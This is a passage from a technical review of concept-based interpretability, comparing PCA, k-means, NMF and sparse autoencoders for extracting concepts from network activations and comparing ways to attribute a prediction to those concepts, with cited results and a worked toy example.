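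Applying semi-NMF again to the concept vectors, with a smaller k, merges specific concepts into general ones. This reverses the recursion in CRAFT, which splits a general concept at an earlier layer. In GPT-2 Small, vectors for individual days merged into vectors for the middle and end of the week, and then into one for "day of the week". A test of broader hierarchies in the two larger models compared the tokens that each vector promoted. In Llama-3.1-8B, the general vector promoted 46% of the tokens that its specific vectors promoted, compared with 5% for randomly matched vectors. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 37% and 0%.

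These experiments used at most 500 concept vectors, while public SAEs for language models can have millions of features. In their survey, Barez and colleagues conclude that semi-NMF can compete with SAEs in small evaluations, but that there are still few systematic comparisons at large scale. Shafran and Geva co-wrote the survey, so this caution comes partly from the method's own developers. Barez and colleagues add that NMF requires a lot of computation when dictionaries are large, and Shafran and colleagues say that scaling up their version will require further engineering.

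## Which of the three methods finds better concepts?

PCA reconstructs activations most accurately, k-means returns the most stable concepts, and people recognise NMF concepts best. The best method therefore depends on which measures matter, and researchers have mainly used six.

| Measure | What researchers calculate | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Size of the residual, relative to the size of the activations | Lower |
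| Sparsity | Share of zeros in the codes U | Higher |
| Stability | Similarity of the concept vectors from different samples of the data | Higher |
| Realism | Distance from each rebuilt activation vector to the nearest real one | Lower |
| Fidelity | Agreement between predictions from the rebuilt and the original activations | Higher |
| Readability | How accurately people match concepts to pictures, or how similarly they describe them | Higher |

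Improving one of these often makes another worse. Using more concepts to rebuild an input's activations can only reduce the error, so sparser codes tend to have larger errors. K-means has the sparsest codes possible. Its rebuilt activations are averages of real ones, so they tend to be realistic, but it reduces thousands of different inputs to only k points. To detect this, Fel and colleagues also measure how far the distribution of rebuilt activations is from that of the real ones. Stability alone doesn't show that concepts are good, because a method that ignored the data and always returned the individual neurons would be perfectly stable.

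A smaller reconstruction error doesn't guarantee better fidelity either. With only one concept in the small example, k-means returns the average, (3, 3), with a squared error of 28, and NMF returns (1, 1), with a squared error of 20. Yet the errors in the four logits add up to 18 for both methods. PCA, using the average and one component, has a squared error of 8, and its logit errors add up to 4.

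### Predictions from rebuilt activations

Zhang and colleagues tested fidelity on two ResNet50 networks, one trained on ImageNet and one on 200 species of birds. For each class, they extracted between 5 and 50 concepts from the last convolutional block with each method. They then rebuilt the activations of new images from those concepts and ran the rest of the network on the result. One measure was the share of images that kept the same predicted label, with only five top classes as candidates. The other was the relative error in the logit of the correct class,

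Σ|f(x) − f̂(x)| / Σ|f(x)|,

where f̂(x) is the logit from the rebuilt activations. The first measure ignores any error too small to change the label. With two k-means centres, for example, the logits in the small example have a relative error of 6/18 = 0.33, but all four keep the right sign.

PCA had the best fidelity on both measures, NMF was close behind, and k-means was worst. Adding concepts made the predictions more faithful but widened the gap between PCA and NMF. Zhang and colleagues point out that, besides allowing negative numbers, PCA has the advantage of starting from the average activation vector, while NMF has to build everything from its k concepts.

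With at least 30 concepts, classifying images from the PCA or NMF reconstructions lowered accuracy by 2–5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who need exact explanations could accept this loss and classify from the reconstructions. The concepts would then account for all of the predictions.

### Matching concepts to pictures

The same researchers recruited 157 people online to test readability. Unlike in the comparison between CRAFT and ACE, all the methods used the same kind of activations and the same display format.

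Each participant worked with one method and one network. They saw an image with one concept highlighted and five candidate concepts from the same class, each illustrated by five example images. They had to pick the candidate that matched the highlighted region, then describe each candidate in one or two words. After five practice images, they did this for 15 test images. Guessing would score 20% on average, and Zhang and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below that. The p-values in the table are for comparisons between NMF and k-means, corrected for multiple comparisons.

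| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA | p-value, NMF and k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% | 0.159 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% | 0.019 |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% | 1.00 |

In readability, NMF clearly beat PCA in all three settings (p < 0.001), but it beat k-means significantly only on Inception-V3. K-means beat PCA on both ResNet50 networks, but not on Inception-V3 (p = 0.754). The claim in the paper's abstract that NMF has "superior performance in interpretability and fidelity" is stronger than these results support, since PCA had better fidelity and NMF's concepts were significantly more readable than those of k-means in only one setting.

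The body of the paper concludes more cautiously that NMF concepts are at least as interpretable as those from k-means. Even this claim is hard to establish with about 17 people per group. A gap of eight percentage points on ResNet50 wasn't statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Zhang and colleagues may have made PCA look worse than it is by illustrating each concept with the images that scored highest on it, because negative scores on a PCA component can also be meaningful. The test used only images that contained a lot of the target concept, so it measures how well people recognise clear cases.

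Participants' impressions were a poor guide to how well they did. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, people who saw PCA concepts reported 78% confidence on average but matched only 38% correctly, while those who saw NMF concepts were equally confident and matched 74%. Satisfaction with the explanations also differed little between methods. Participants' descriptions of the concepts differed clearly only for birds, where people used more similar words for NMF and k-means concepts than for PCA components.

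### Error, stability and realism

Fel and colleagues compared the methods on ten ImageNet classes, using the penultimate layer of three networks. Each cell lists results for EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, in that order.

| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 |
| Share of zeros in codes (higher is better) | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 |
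| Instability (lower is better) | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 |
| Change in distribution (lower is better) | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 |
| Distance from real activations (lower is better) | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

The paper defines sparsity as the share of non-zero entries, but the values it reports must be shares of zeros, because a k-means code has only one non-zero entry. It also calls the third measure stability, although lower values mean more stable concepts.

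Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF offers the best compromise. Its reconstruction error is at most 0.03 higher than PCA's, whereas the error of k-means is 0.11 or 0.12 higher, and its concepts are much more stable than PCA's. NMF is rarely the worst of the three methods, but it is the outright best in only one of the 15 comparisons, the change in distribution on EfficientNetV2. PCA is still the best choice for an analyst who only cares about reconstruction, and k-means is the best choice for one who only cares about stability.

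The stability scores may also exaggerate PCA's weakness. Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from different subsets of the images, paired the most similar vectors and measured the cosine similarity within each pair. Vectors with no negative entries always have a cosine similarity of at least 0. In the small example, the two k-means centres, (4.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 4.5), have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so even pairing the wrong centres would give a fairly high score. Two different PCA components have a cosine similarity of 0. PCA's score can also fall if one subset gives v and another gives −v, unless the calculation ignores the sign.

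*Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) repeats most of the comparison on two sets of images. One contains two ImageNet classes, ambulances and recreational vehicles. The other, HAM10000, contains close-up photographs of melanomas and harmless moles. The results for the skin images are below, in the order ResNet-50, DenseNet-201 and MobileNet-V2.

| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
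|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.27 / 0.41 / 0.30 | 0.37 / 0.50 / 0.41 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.32 |
| Share of zeros in codes | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.35 / 0.34 / 0.40 |
| Instability | 0.37 / 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.02 / 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.07 / 0.09 / 0.11 |
| Distance from real activations | 0.06 / 0.13 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.11 / 0.07 |

The pattern also holds for medical images. The vehicle pictures gave similar rankings, except that NMF's reconstructions were the furthest from real activations on ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2. The distances on those two networks were 0.16 and 0.20 for NMF, 0.15 and 0.19 for PCA, and 0.14 and 0.17 for k-means. The differences are small, but they show that avoiding negative numbers isn't enough to make activations realistic.

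NMF's error on DenseNet-201 is 0.01 lower than PCA's, which looks like a mistake. The Eckart–Young theorem rules this out if the measure is the total squared error on the data used to find the concepts, but it can happen if the measure uses new images or averages the errors differently. In either case, the difference is too small to matter much.

Hossain and colleagues judge that NMF has the best overall balance and build an image classifier on its concepts. On a set of 200 skin photographs, the classifier separated melanomas from moles better than an ordinary ResNet-50, while using only two of its ten concepts per image on average. The classifier uses the NMF codes to select and weight patches of the image, but it also receives the original activations of those patches, so its performance isn't evidence that the codes preserve what the network needs.

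Weighing the measures remains a matter of judgement. Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers use incompatible measures and often omit simple baselines, such as random activations. They propose judging an explanation by five standards: whether it credits the right parts of the network, how completely it covers the behaviour, how stable it is, how it fares in causal tests and how readable it is to people. Stability is the only one of these standards measured in the last two tables.

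### Recovering known concepts

Artificial images make it possible to check whether a method finds the right concepts. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* uses images generated from 15 shapes in random colours, where each shape has a 50% chance of appearing. Each image has 15 labels that depend on only five of the shapes, and the task is to recover those five from a network trained to predict the labels.

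Twenty people judged the results. For each concept vector, they saw the ten image patches closest to it and picked the shape that the patches had in common. Each person judged two methods, so eight people judged each method.

| Method | Relevant shapes found, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| ACE, using image segments | 2.75 |
| ACE, using patches | 3.0 |
| K-means | 3.75 |
| PCA | 3.875 |
| The paper's own method | 5.0 |

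PCA got only one more answer right than k-means, 31 out of 40 compared with 30. The researchers didn't test NMF. Their own method had an advantage because it looks for vectors from which a small network can recover the original predictions, while PCA and k-means use only the activations. If PCA or k-means found one of the other ten shapes, that counted as an error, even if the network did represent the shape. The test therefore measures a combination of finding concepts and picking the relevant ones.

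The paper's method also came first on a measure called completeness. This is the accuracy a small trained network can achieve from the concept scores, divided by the original network's accuracy, after subtracting the accuracy of guessing from both. This result is less surprising because the method is designed to maximise completeness.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, ran a test that comes closer to comparing all three methods, though it uses semi-NMF in place of NMF. It also includes SAEs. They made 12 sets of collages. Each collage showed four different objects, such as types of gem, drawn from between 9 and 20 possibilities. They ran the collages through pretrained networks and extracted as many concepts as there were types of object. For each object, they found the concept and threshold that best separated the collages with that object from those without it. The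 table gives the average accuracy.

| Method | ResNet50 | DINOv2 | SigLIP | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 76.2% | 76.8% | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| PCA | 82.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 80.8% |
| Semi-NMF | 83.3% | 83.0% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| Standard SAE (TopK) | 81.5% | 81.4% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| Archetypal SAE | 96.3% | 94.8% | 96.0% | 96.2% |

A detector that always answers "absent" is right 80% of the time with 20 types of object and 56% of the time with nine, so these accuracies are less impressive than they look. K-means does worst, as expected given that every collage contains four objects and a k-means code can contain only one concept. Semi-NMF beats PCA on all four networks, but by just 0.4 percentage points on ResNet50, the only convolutional one.

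Standard SAEs did no better than semi-NMF. The archetypal SAE, the paper's own method, did far better than either. It requires each concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations, or of k-means centres that stand in for them. That restriction alone can't explain the better score, because convex NMF also builds its concept vectors from real activations and scored about the same as k-means.

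### Beyond ReLU image classifiers

For image classifiers with ReLU layers, the evidence supports NMF over PCA when people have to interpret the concepts. Readability is a weaker reason to choose NMF over k-means than fidelity, reconstruction and having codes that record how much of each concept is present.

This preference may not hold for transformers. Zhang and colleagues' participants only saw concepts from convolutional networks, and transformers require semi-NMF instead of NMF, which gives less reason to expect readable parts. The collages provide some support for semi-NMF on transformers, but they test whether a concept can detect an object, not whether a person can recognise the concept.

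SAEs also compare better with these methods on transformers, at least for reconstruction. *Archetypal SAE* compares dictionaries of 2,000 concepts on DINOv2, with about 90% of each code set to zero. Semi-NMF explained 67% of the variance in the activations and convex NMF 55%, compared with 84–90% for standard SAEs. The standard SAEs were less stable, and their concept vectors were further from real activations. The archetypal version explained 89% of the variance and was about as stable as semi-NMF. Another reason to prefer SAEs is that researchers can train them in small batches on hundreds of millions of tokens, which the usual algorithms for k-means, PCA and NMF aren't designed for.

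For language models, there is even less reason to treat any of the three methods as the default. Semi-NMF did better than SAEs at steering in Shafran and colleagues' test, but the test was small. K-means has worked well for grouping words in context, and PCA for comparing characters or emotions that researchers had chosen in advance. Those studies addressed different questions with different data, so comparing their scores can't show which method finds better concepts.

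## How is a prediction divided among the concepts?

Once a method has returned its concepts, the second step divides responsibility for the prediction among them. Fel and colleagues set this step up in 2023 by replacing an input's activations with their reconstruction,

y = g(uVᵀ),

where y is the logit of the class being explained. With the dictionary V fixed, y depends only on the k codes in u. Any technique that measures how pixels affect a network's output can therefore measure how concepts affect it. Earlier work on concepts had used very few of these techniques, and Fel and colleagues adapted seven more.

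### Nudging a concept

The cheapest score is the rate at which the logit changes as the amount of concept i grows:

∂y/∂uᵢ = ∇g(uVᵀ) · vᵢ.

Here ∇g lists the derivative of the logit with respect to each activation. One backward pass through the head gives every concept's score. The score is the directional derivative that Kim and colleagues used to test whether the concept of stripes influenced zebra predictions, except that they calculated it at the real activations and scaled the concept vector to length 1.

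The score that Kim and colleagues report for a whole class, which ACE also uses to rank its clusters, is the TCAV score ("testing with concept activation vectors"):

TCAV score = (inputs of the class with a positive derivative) / (all inputs of the class).

The size of the derivative doesn't matter, although Kim and colleagues mention that one could take it into account. ICE uses the same derivative.

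A derivative describes what would happen if the input contained slightly more of a concept. It can be large even if the input contains none of it. Multiplying by the code fixes this:

uᵢ × ∂y/∂uᵢ.

This "gradient times input" score estimates how much the logit would fall if the concept disappeared, assuming the logit keeps changing at its current rate. It takes no more computation than the derivative.

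Derivatives in large networks are also noisy. Fel and colleagues argue in *CRAFT* that the noise gets worse the further the chosen layer is from the output. One remedy, SmoothGrad, adds small random numbers to the codes and averages the derivative over many repetitions (30 in the 2023 experiments).

### Removing a concept

Occlusion sets one code to zero and measures the drop in the logit:

g(uVᵀ) − g(u₋ᵢVᵀ),

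where u₋ᵢ is u with its i-th entry replaced by 0. For k concepts, this takes k + 1 runs of the head. It needs no derivatives and makes no assumption about how the logit changes in between. But it removes each concept while all the others are still present, so if two concepts only matter together, both get the full credit.

Integrated gradients avoids this double counting by increasing all the codes together, from zero to their actual values, and adding up each concept's effect along the way:

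uᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂uᵢ (αuVᵀ) dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the amount of each concept goes from zero to its actual value in the input. At each point on the path, the change in the logit is the sum of the changes due to each code, so the scores add up exactly to g(uVᵀ) − g(0). Fel and colleagues approximate the integral with 30 points, which requires about 30 backward passes.

### Varying the concepts at random

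*CRAFT* uses Sobol indices, which come from sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertainty in a model's inputs affects its output. The method multiplies each code by a random number between 0 and 1, called a mask, and runs the head on the result. Repeating this many times makes the logit vary. The total Sobol index of concept i is the share of that variance which would remain, on average, if every mask except the i-th were fixed:

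Sᵢ = E[ Var(Y | all masks except mᵢ) ] / Var(Y), with Y = g((u ⊙ m)Vᵀ).

One can estimate the numerator by drawing sets of masks, redrawing only mᵢ in each set, and taking half the average squared change in the logit. Fel and colleagues used 32 sets in their 2023 experiments, which requires more than 32 runs of the head for each concept. But the index covers the full range of amounts and includes the concept's interactions with the others.

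Fel and colleagues compared Sobol indices with TCAV scores on more than 100,000 images. They removed concepts from the reconstruction in order of importance, or added them to an empty reconstruction, and recorded the logit. The logit curves were steeper with Sobol indices, meaning that the highest-ranked concepts had larger effects. This was also true for concepts from PCA and two other factorisation methods. However, TCAV is a fairly weak baseline because its scores don't reflect the size of each derivative.

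### Averaging over orders of arrival

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. Imagine adding the concepts one at a time in a random order and recording how much the logit changes when concept i arrives. Its Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

sᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ value(S ∪ {i}) − value(S) ].

The sum covers every set S of concepts that leaves out i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the concepts in S arrive before i, and value(S) is the logit when only those concepts are present. The shares add up to the difference between the value with all the concepts and the value with none. The exact calculation needs the value of all 2ᵏ possible sets of concepts, which is 1,024 sets for ten concepts and over a million for 20.

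We can compare the scores on an input with activations (5, 7), which is one unit of (3, 1) plus two units of (1, 3). The head from the small example, 2 × eyes − 1 × mouth, gives a logit of 3. A second, hypothetical head instead multiplies the two codes and outputs 5 × u₁ × u₂, which is 10 for this input.

| Score | Calculations needed | Adding head (logit 3) | Multiplying head (logit 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
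| Derivative | 1 backward pass | 5 and −1 | 10 and 5 |
| Gradient times code | 1 backward pass | 5 and −2 | 10 and 10 |
| Occlusion | k + 1 runs | 5 and −2 | 10 and 10 |
| Integrated gradients | about 30 backward passes | 5 and −2 | 5 and 5 |
| Shapley values | 2ᵏ runs | 5 and −2 | 5 and 5 |
| Total Sobol index | over 32 runs per concept | 0.86 and 0.14 | 0.57 and 0.57 |

With the adding head, four of the six methods give the same scores. With the multiplying head, neither concept has any effect without the other. Gradient times code and occlusion each assign the full logit of 10 to both concepts, so their scores add up to twice the logit. Integrated gradients and Shapley values split the 10 equally between the concepts. The Sobol indices add up to 1.14 because each one includes the interaction.

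### At the penultimate layer

The agreement in the third column isn't a coincidence. At the penultimate layer, the head is y = a · w + b, where w contains the weights for the class. We can write the activations as the reconstruction plus a residual, e, and multiply out:

y = u₁(v₁ · w) + u₂(v₂ · w) + … + uₖ(vₖ · w) + e · w + b.

Concept i therefore contributes

cᵢ = uᵢ(vᵢ · w),

the amount of the concept multiplied by the effect of one unit of it.

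Most of the scores reduce to this formula. The derivative is vᵢ · w for every input, so multiplying it by the code gives cᵢ. Setting uᵢ to zero lowers the logit by cᵢ regardless of the other concepts' values, so occlusion and Shapley values also give cᵢ. Integrated gradients gives the same result because the derivative is constant along the path. The appendix by Fel and colleagues gives half this amount, which seems to be a differentiation error, but halving every score doesn't change the ranking. RISE, which averages the logit over random masks while keeping concept i at full strength, gives cᵢ/2 plus a constant.

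SmoothGrad returns the plain derivative, because the derivative is constant and averaging doesn't change it. VarGrad, a variant that uses the variance of the derivative instead of its average, gives zero for every concept. The TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, unless the effect is exactly zero, because the derivative has the same sign for all inputs.

Sobol indices lose the sign of a contribution. With a linear head, the random logit is Y = c₁m₁ + … + cₖmₖ + b. A random number drawn evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so varying mᵢ alone gives a variance of cᵢ²/12. Varying all the masks gives the sum of these variances, and the twelfths cancel:

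Sᵢ = cᵢ² / (c₁² + … + cₖ²).

For the input (5, 7), the contributions are 5 and −2, so the indices are 25/29 = 0.86 and 4/29 = 0.14. The indices would be the same if the second concept had raised the logit by 2 instead of lowering it. P4's logit of −2 comes entirely from the vector (1, 3), so that concept gets the maximum index of 1, even though it is evidence against the class.

### Why this ranking is optimal

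Fel and colleagues judge a set of scores by how well it predicts the effect of removing concepts. In the deletion test, they set the codes to zero one at a time, starting with the concept ranked most important, and plot the logit after each step. A lower area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts with every code at zero and restores the most important concepts first, so a higher area is better.

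At the penultimate layer, no ranking can beat the one by cᵢ on either test. The paper's proof uses matroids, a general tool for showing when it is optimal to take the best available item at each step, but a short proof is possible without them.

1. Removing a set of concepts lowers the reconstructed logit by the sum of their contributions. Nothing else changes, because the head is linear.
2. Suppose we may remove exactly n concepts. If we remove one with a smaller contribution and keep one with a larger contribution, swapping them lowers the logit further. The lowest possible logit therefore comes from removing the n largest contributions.
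3. The n + 1 largest contributions include the n largest. One ranking, from largest to smallest cᵢ, therefore gives the lowest possible logit at every step.
4. A curve that is as low as possible at every step also has the smallest possible area beneath it.
5. For insertion, the same argument applies to the concepts restored. Restoring the n largest contributions gives the highest possible logit with n concepts.

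Gradient times code, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all rank concepts by cᵢ, so all four are optimal. They are also optimal on a third test, which removes random sets of concepts of a fixed size and measures the correlation between each set's total score and the resulting drop in the logit. The drop equals the sum of the removed concepts' contributions, so the correlation is 1.

The theorem doesn't cover Sobol indices. Suppose three concepts contribute 5, 2 and −3 to a logit, and the constant is zero. Removing them in order of contribution takes the logit from 4 to −1, then −3, then 0. Their Sobol indices are 0.66, 0.11 and 0.24, so ranking by Sobol index would remove the concept that contributes −3 second, which raises the logit from −1 to 2. In the rest of their 2023 paper, Fel and colleagues used integrated gradients instead of the Sobol indices they had introduced in *CRAFT*.

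This theorem is about ranking the concepts in a given dictionary. The tests start from the reconstruction uVᵀ, so they ignore the residual, and they do not check whether V contains the concepts the network uses. Any dictionary, even one made of random vectors, has an optimal ranking of this kind. In the small example, a k-means code has one active concept, so its ranking is automatically optimal.

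The proof also holds only for a linear head. In experiments on four successive blocks of ResNet50, eight scoring methods did better on average in the later blocks. Fel and colleagues take this as a reason to work at the penultimate layer, where the scores are exact. An analyst who wants the simpler patterns found in earlier layers loses that guarantee.

### Dividing P2's logit

P2 = (6, 2) has a logit of 10. The three dictionaries from the earlier sections divide this logit differently, although they use the same formula for cᵢ.

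NMF returned the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3), which contribute 5 and −1 per unit to the prediction. P2 contains two units of the first vector and none of the second, so their shares are 2 × 5 = 10 and 0 × (−1) = 0.

PCA starts from the average, (3, 3), which has a logit of 3. P2 differs from the average by (3, −1), which is the sum of (2, −2) along "eyes minus mouth" and (1, 1) along "eyes plus mouth". The head gives 2 × 2 + 2 = 6 for the first part and 2 − 1 = 1 for the second.

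K-means replaces P2 with its cluster's centre, (4.5, 1.5), which has a logit of 7.5. The residual, (1.5, 0.5), contributes the other 2.5.

| Dictionary | Shares of the concepts | Left outside the concepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | (3, 1): 10; (1, 3): 0 | 0 | 10 |
| PCA | Eyes minus mouth: 6; eyes plus mouth: 1 | Average: 3 | 10 |
| K-means | Centre of P1 and P2: 7.5 | Residual: 2.5 | 10 |

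All three divisions are arithmetically correct, but the shares measure slightly different things because a code of zero means something different in each method. In NMF, setting both codes to zero leaves an input with no activations. In PCA, it leaves the average input, so the shares of 6 and 1 account for P2 scoring 7 more than average.

The k-means residual is the difference from the cluster's centre, which describes a typical member. P2 contains more of everything than that typical member. P1 has the same code, so it gets the same 7.5, but its residual contributes −2.5, for a total of 5.

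### Are the concepts sufficient?

Even when a prediction is divided exactly among the concepts, they may not capture enough of the network's reasoning. Researchers call a set of concepts complete if it does, but they use "completeness" in two different senses.

One is the accuracy-based score from *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. For each part of an input, such as an image patch, the method takes the dot product of the scaled activations with each concept vector and replaces values below a threshold with zero. A small network with 500 hidden units then learns to turn these scores back into activations, which go through the original head. The completeness score is

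η = (accuracy from concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (original accuracy − accuracy of guessing).

A score of 0 means predictions from the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means the concepts preserve all of the original accuracy. Keeping the original head ties the measure to the network being explained. But the small network can use any pattern in the concept scores, so a concept that merely occurs alongside a class may also raise accuracy.

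The paper illustrates the need for such a measure with a network that outputs 1 if an odd number of its m concepts are present, where each concept is present half the time. Knowing all m concepts determines the output, so η is 1, but knowing any m − 1 of them is no better than guessing, so η is 0. A list of concepts with high individual scores could therefore explain none of the network's accuracy.

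ConceptSHAP divides η among the concepts using the Shapley formula, with η(S) as the value of a set S of concepts. Suppose concept A alone has a completeness of 0.6, concept B alone has 0.4, and the two together have 0.8. A adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its share averages 0.5. B adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its share averages 0.3. In the odd-number example, each of the m concepts gets 1/m, because only the last concept added increases η and each is equally likely to be last.

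The paper's argument for this formula is that only it satisfies four conditions. The shares must add up to the total completeness. Two concepts that always add the same amount must get equal shares, and a concept that never adds anything must get zero. If one completeness measure is a weighted sum of two others, its shares must be the same weighted sum of theirs. The last condition makes it possible to measure completeness separately for each class and still recover the overall shares as a weighted average.

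With many concepts, there are too many sets to calculate the shares exactly, so in practice one has to estimate them from a sample of sets. In an experiment on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the method found 53 concepts, which form about 9,000 trillion sets. Because the dictionary covered all the classes, the same concept could be important for several. Grass, for example, mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

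An experiment on film reviews shows that a share of completeness is not a share of a logit. The paper extracted four concepts, with a combined completeness of 0.97, from a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. It then added five typical phrases for a concept to the end of each test review and measured the average prediction, which had been 0.516 before the addition.

| Frequent words in the concept | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction after adding phrases |
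|---|---|---|
| "worst", "awful", "waste" | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| "not", "too", "even" | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| "like", "love", "character" | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| "excellent", "perfect", "hilarious" | 0.141 | 0.678 |

The concept represented by "worst" and "awful" lowered the prediction far more than the one represented by "not" and "too", yet it had a lower ConceptSHAP score. The paper suggests that the milder concept helps to identify weakly negative reviews, which the stronger one misses. So a concept can help get many predictions right without having a large effect on any of them. The published scores add up to 0.90, not the 0.97 that the first condition requires, so small differences between them are weak evidence that one concept contributes more than another.

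### Shares that add up to the logit

Completeness in the other sense means that the concepts' shares add up exactly to the output. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) guarantees this at the penultimate layer by treating whatever the other concepts don't capture as one more concept.

One method defines a concept as a subspace, such as a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, instead of a single vector. To find the subspaces, it collects activation vectors from every position in a set of images and expresses each vector as a combination of as few of the others as possible. These combinations tend to use vectors from the same subspace, so they show which vectors to group together. PCA then finds a set of directions for each group. The method also adds the orthogonal complement, which contains every direction at right angles to all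 the concepts.

Any activation vector can now be split into one part per concept plus a part in the complement:

a = a¹ + a² + … + aᵏ + a^⊥.

Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives

y − b = a¹ · w + a² · w + … + aᵏ · w + a^⊥ · w.

Each term is one concept's share, and the shares plus the constant b add up to the logit. If every concept is a single line, aⁱ is uᵢvᵢ and concept i's share is cᵢ, as before.

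The shares are meaningful only if the split is unique. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that no two subspaces overlap, which doesn't quite guarantee uniqueness. For example, three different lines in a plane don't overlap, but there are many ways to write a vector in that plane as a sum of parts along them. In their experiments, the concepts for a class had roughly 200 dimensions in total, out of 2,048, so this problem is unlikely.

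Suppose the only concept in the small example is the line along (3, 1), so the complement is the line along (1, −3). P2 lies entirely on the concept's line, so the concept contributes all of P2's logit of 10. P4 = (2, 6) splits into (3.6, 1.2) on the concept's line and (−1.6, 4.8) on the complement. These parts contribute 6 and −8, which add up exactly to P4's logit of −2, but most of P4's explanation is now in the complement, which has no interpretation of its own.

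Vielhaben and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the weight vector w the concepts cover:

η = 1 − |w^⊥|² / |w|²,

where w^⊥ is the part of w in the complement. This η shares its symbol and name with the accuracy-based score, but it depends only on the weights and the concept subspaces. For the single concept (3, 1), it is 0.5. The accuracy-based score can be 1 for the same concept. If the network predicts the class whenever the logit is positive, it only has to separate P1 and P2 from P3 and P4. After scaling, their dot products with the concept are 1 and 0.6, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them perfectly.

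In one of the paper's examples, the network identifies a police van in a photograph. The concepts appear to be windows and livery, more livery, blue lights, buildings and tyres. The first two account for most of the logit. All five concepts make positive contributions, and only the complement's is negative. Doing the same calculation at each position in the image, before the network averages over positions, gives a heatmap for each concept. Averaging a heatmap over positions recovers that concept's contribution to the logit.

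Vielhaben and colleagues' method needed an average of 4.8 concepts per class to reach an η of 0.5, while PCA needed 146.7, and they conclude that their explanations are more concise. But each of their concepts has about 44 dimensions, so the concepts use more directions in total than PCA does. The explanation is shorter because it groups the directions, and a person still has to work out what the directions in each group have in common.

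Grouping changes how responsibility is spread. For a photograph of a golden retriever, one PCA component had nearly all the responsibility, while four of the five subspace concepts had a noticeable share. In a test on ten classes, the researchers covered up the image regions belonging to each concept, starting with the most relevant. With PCA, accuracy fell after the first concept was covered and then levelled off, but with the subspaces it kept falling, and faster than with ACE or with subspaces built from k-means clusters.

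### From one image to a whole class

The contributions cᵢ explain the prediction for a single input, but people often want to know how a network recognises a class. The simplest approach is to average the contributions over several inputs. Across the four inputs of the small example, the vector (3, 1) contributes 3.75 on average and (1, 3) contributes −0.75, which add up to the average logit of 3. Vielhaben and colleagues also measure a concept's importance to a class by the length of the part of w that lies in the concept's subspace, which requires no images.

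Both approaches give each concept a single number for the class, which doesn't show whether the network recognises different images in different ways. Fel and colleagues therefore find the concept with the highest score in each image and calculate two numbers from the results.

- Prevalence is how often the concept has the highest score.
- Reliability is the share of those images that the network classifies correctly.

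Suppose concept A has the highest score in 80 of 100 images and concept B has the highest score in the other 20. If the network correctly classifies 76 of A's images and 10 of B's, A has a prevalence of 80% and a reliability of 95%, while B has a prevalence of 20% and a reliability of 50%. Both measures use only the highest-scoring concept in each image, so a concept that always comes a close second has a prevalence of zero.

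Fel and colleagues also plot the images so that those with similar concept scores are close together. Two photographs with different activations can be neighbours if the same concepts account for their predictions. For espresso, the plot separates images according to whether the network recognises them by the foam, the latte art, the cup's handle or, most often, the coffee itself.

For lemons, they found four concepts, which they interpreted as the texture of the peel, the shape of a wedge, a pile of round yellow objects, and green objects hanging on a tree. The peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. When the pile was the most important, the network was right only 40% of the time. That figure must come from a small number of images, since the pile, the wedge and the green objects share the remaining 10%.

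The same scores help explain individual mistakes. The network classified an orange as a lemon largely because of its peel, the most prevalent concept, so even that concept can lead to errors. The network also classified a cathedral roof as a lemon, and the most important concept for that prediction was the wedge shape.

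## When do responsibility scores mislead?

At the penultimate layer, ranking concepts by their contributions is provably optimal, but only for the reconstructed logit and the dictionary used. Suppose an analyst runs NMF on the small example with a single concept. The best concept vector is (1, 1), which reconstructs P4 = (2, 6) as (4, 4), with a logit of 4. The concept gets all 4 units of responsibility, and removing it lowers the reconstructed logit to 0, so it passes a deletion test. But P4's real logit is −2. The explanation omits the residual, (−2, 2), which contributes −6.

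### When the residual carries the decision

The effect of a residual on the logit depends on its direction as well as its length. In the small example, a residual of length 1 along (2, −1) changes the logit by 2.24, while one of the same length along (1, 2) doesn't change it. NMF's objective penalises both equally.

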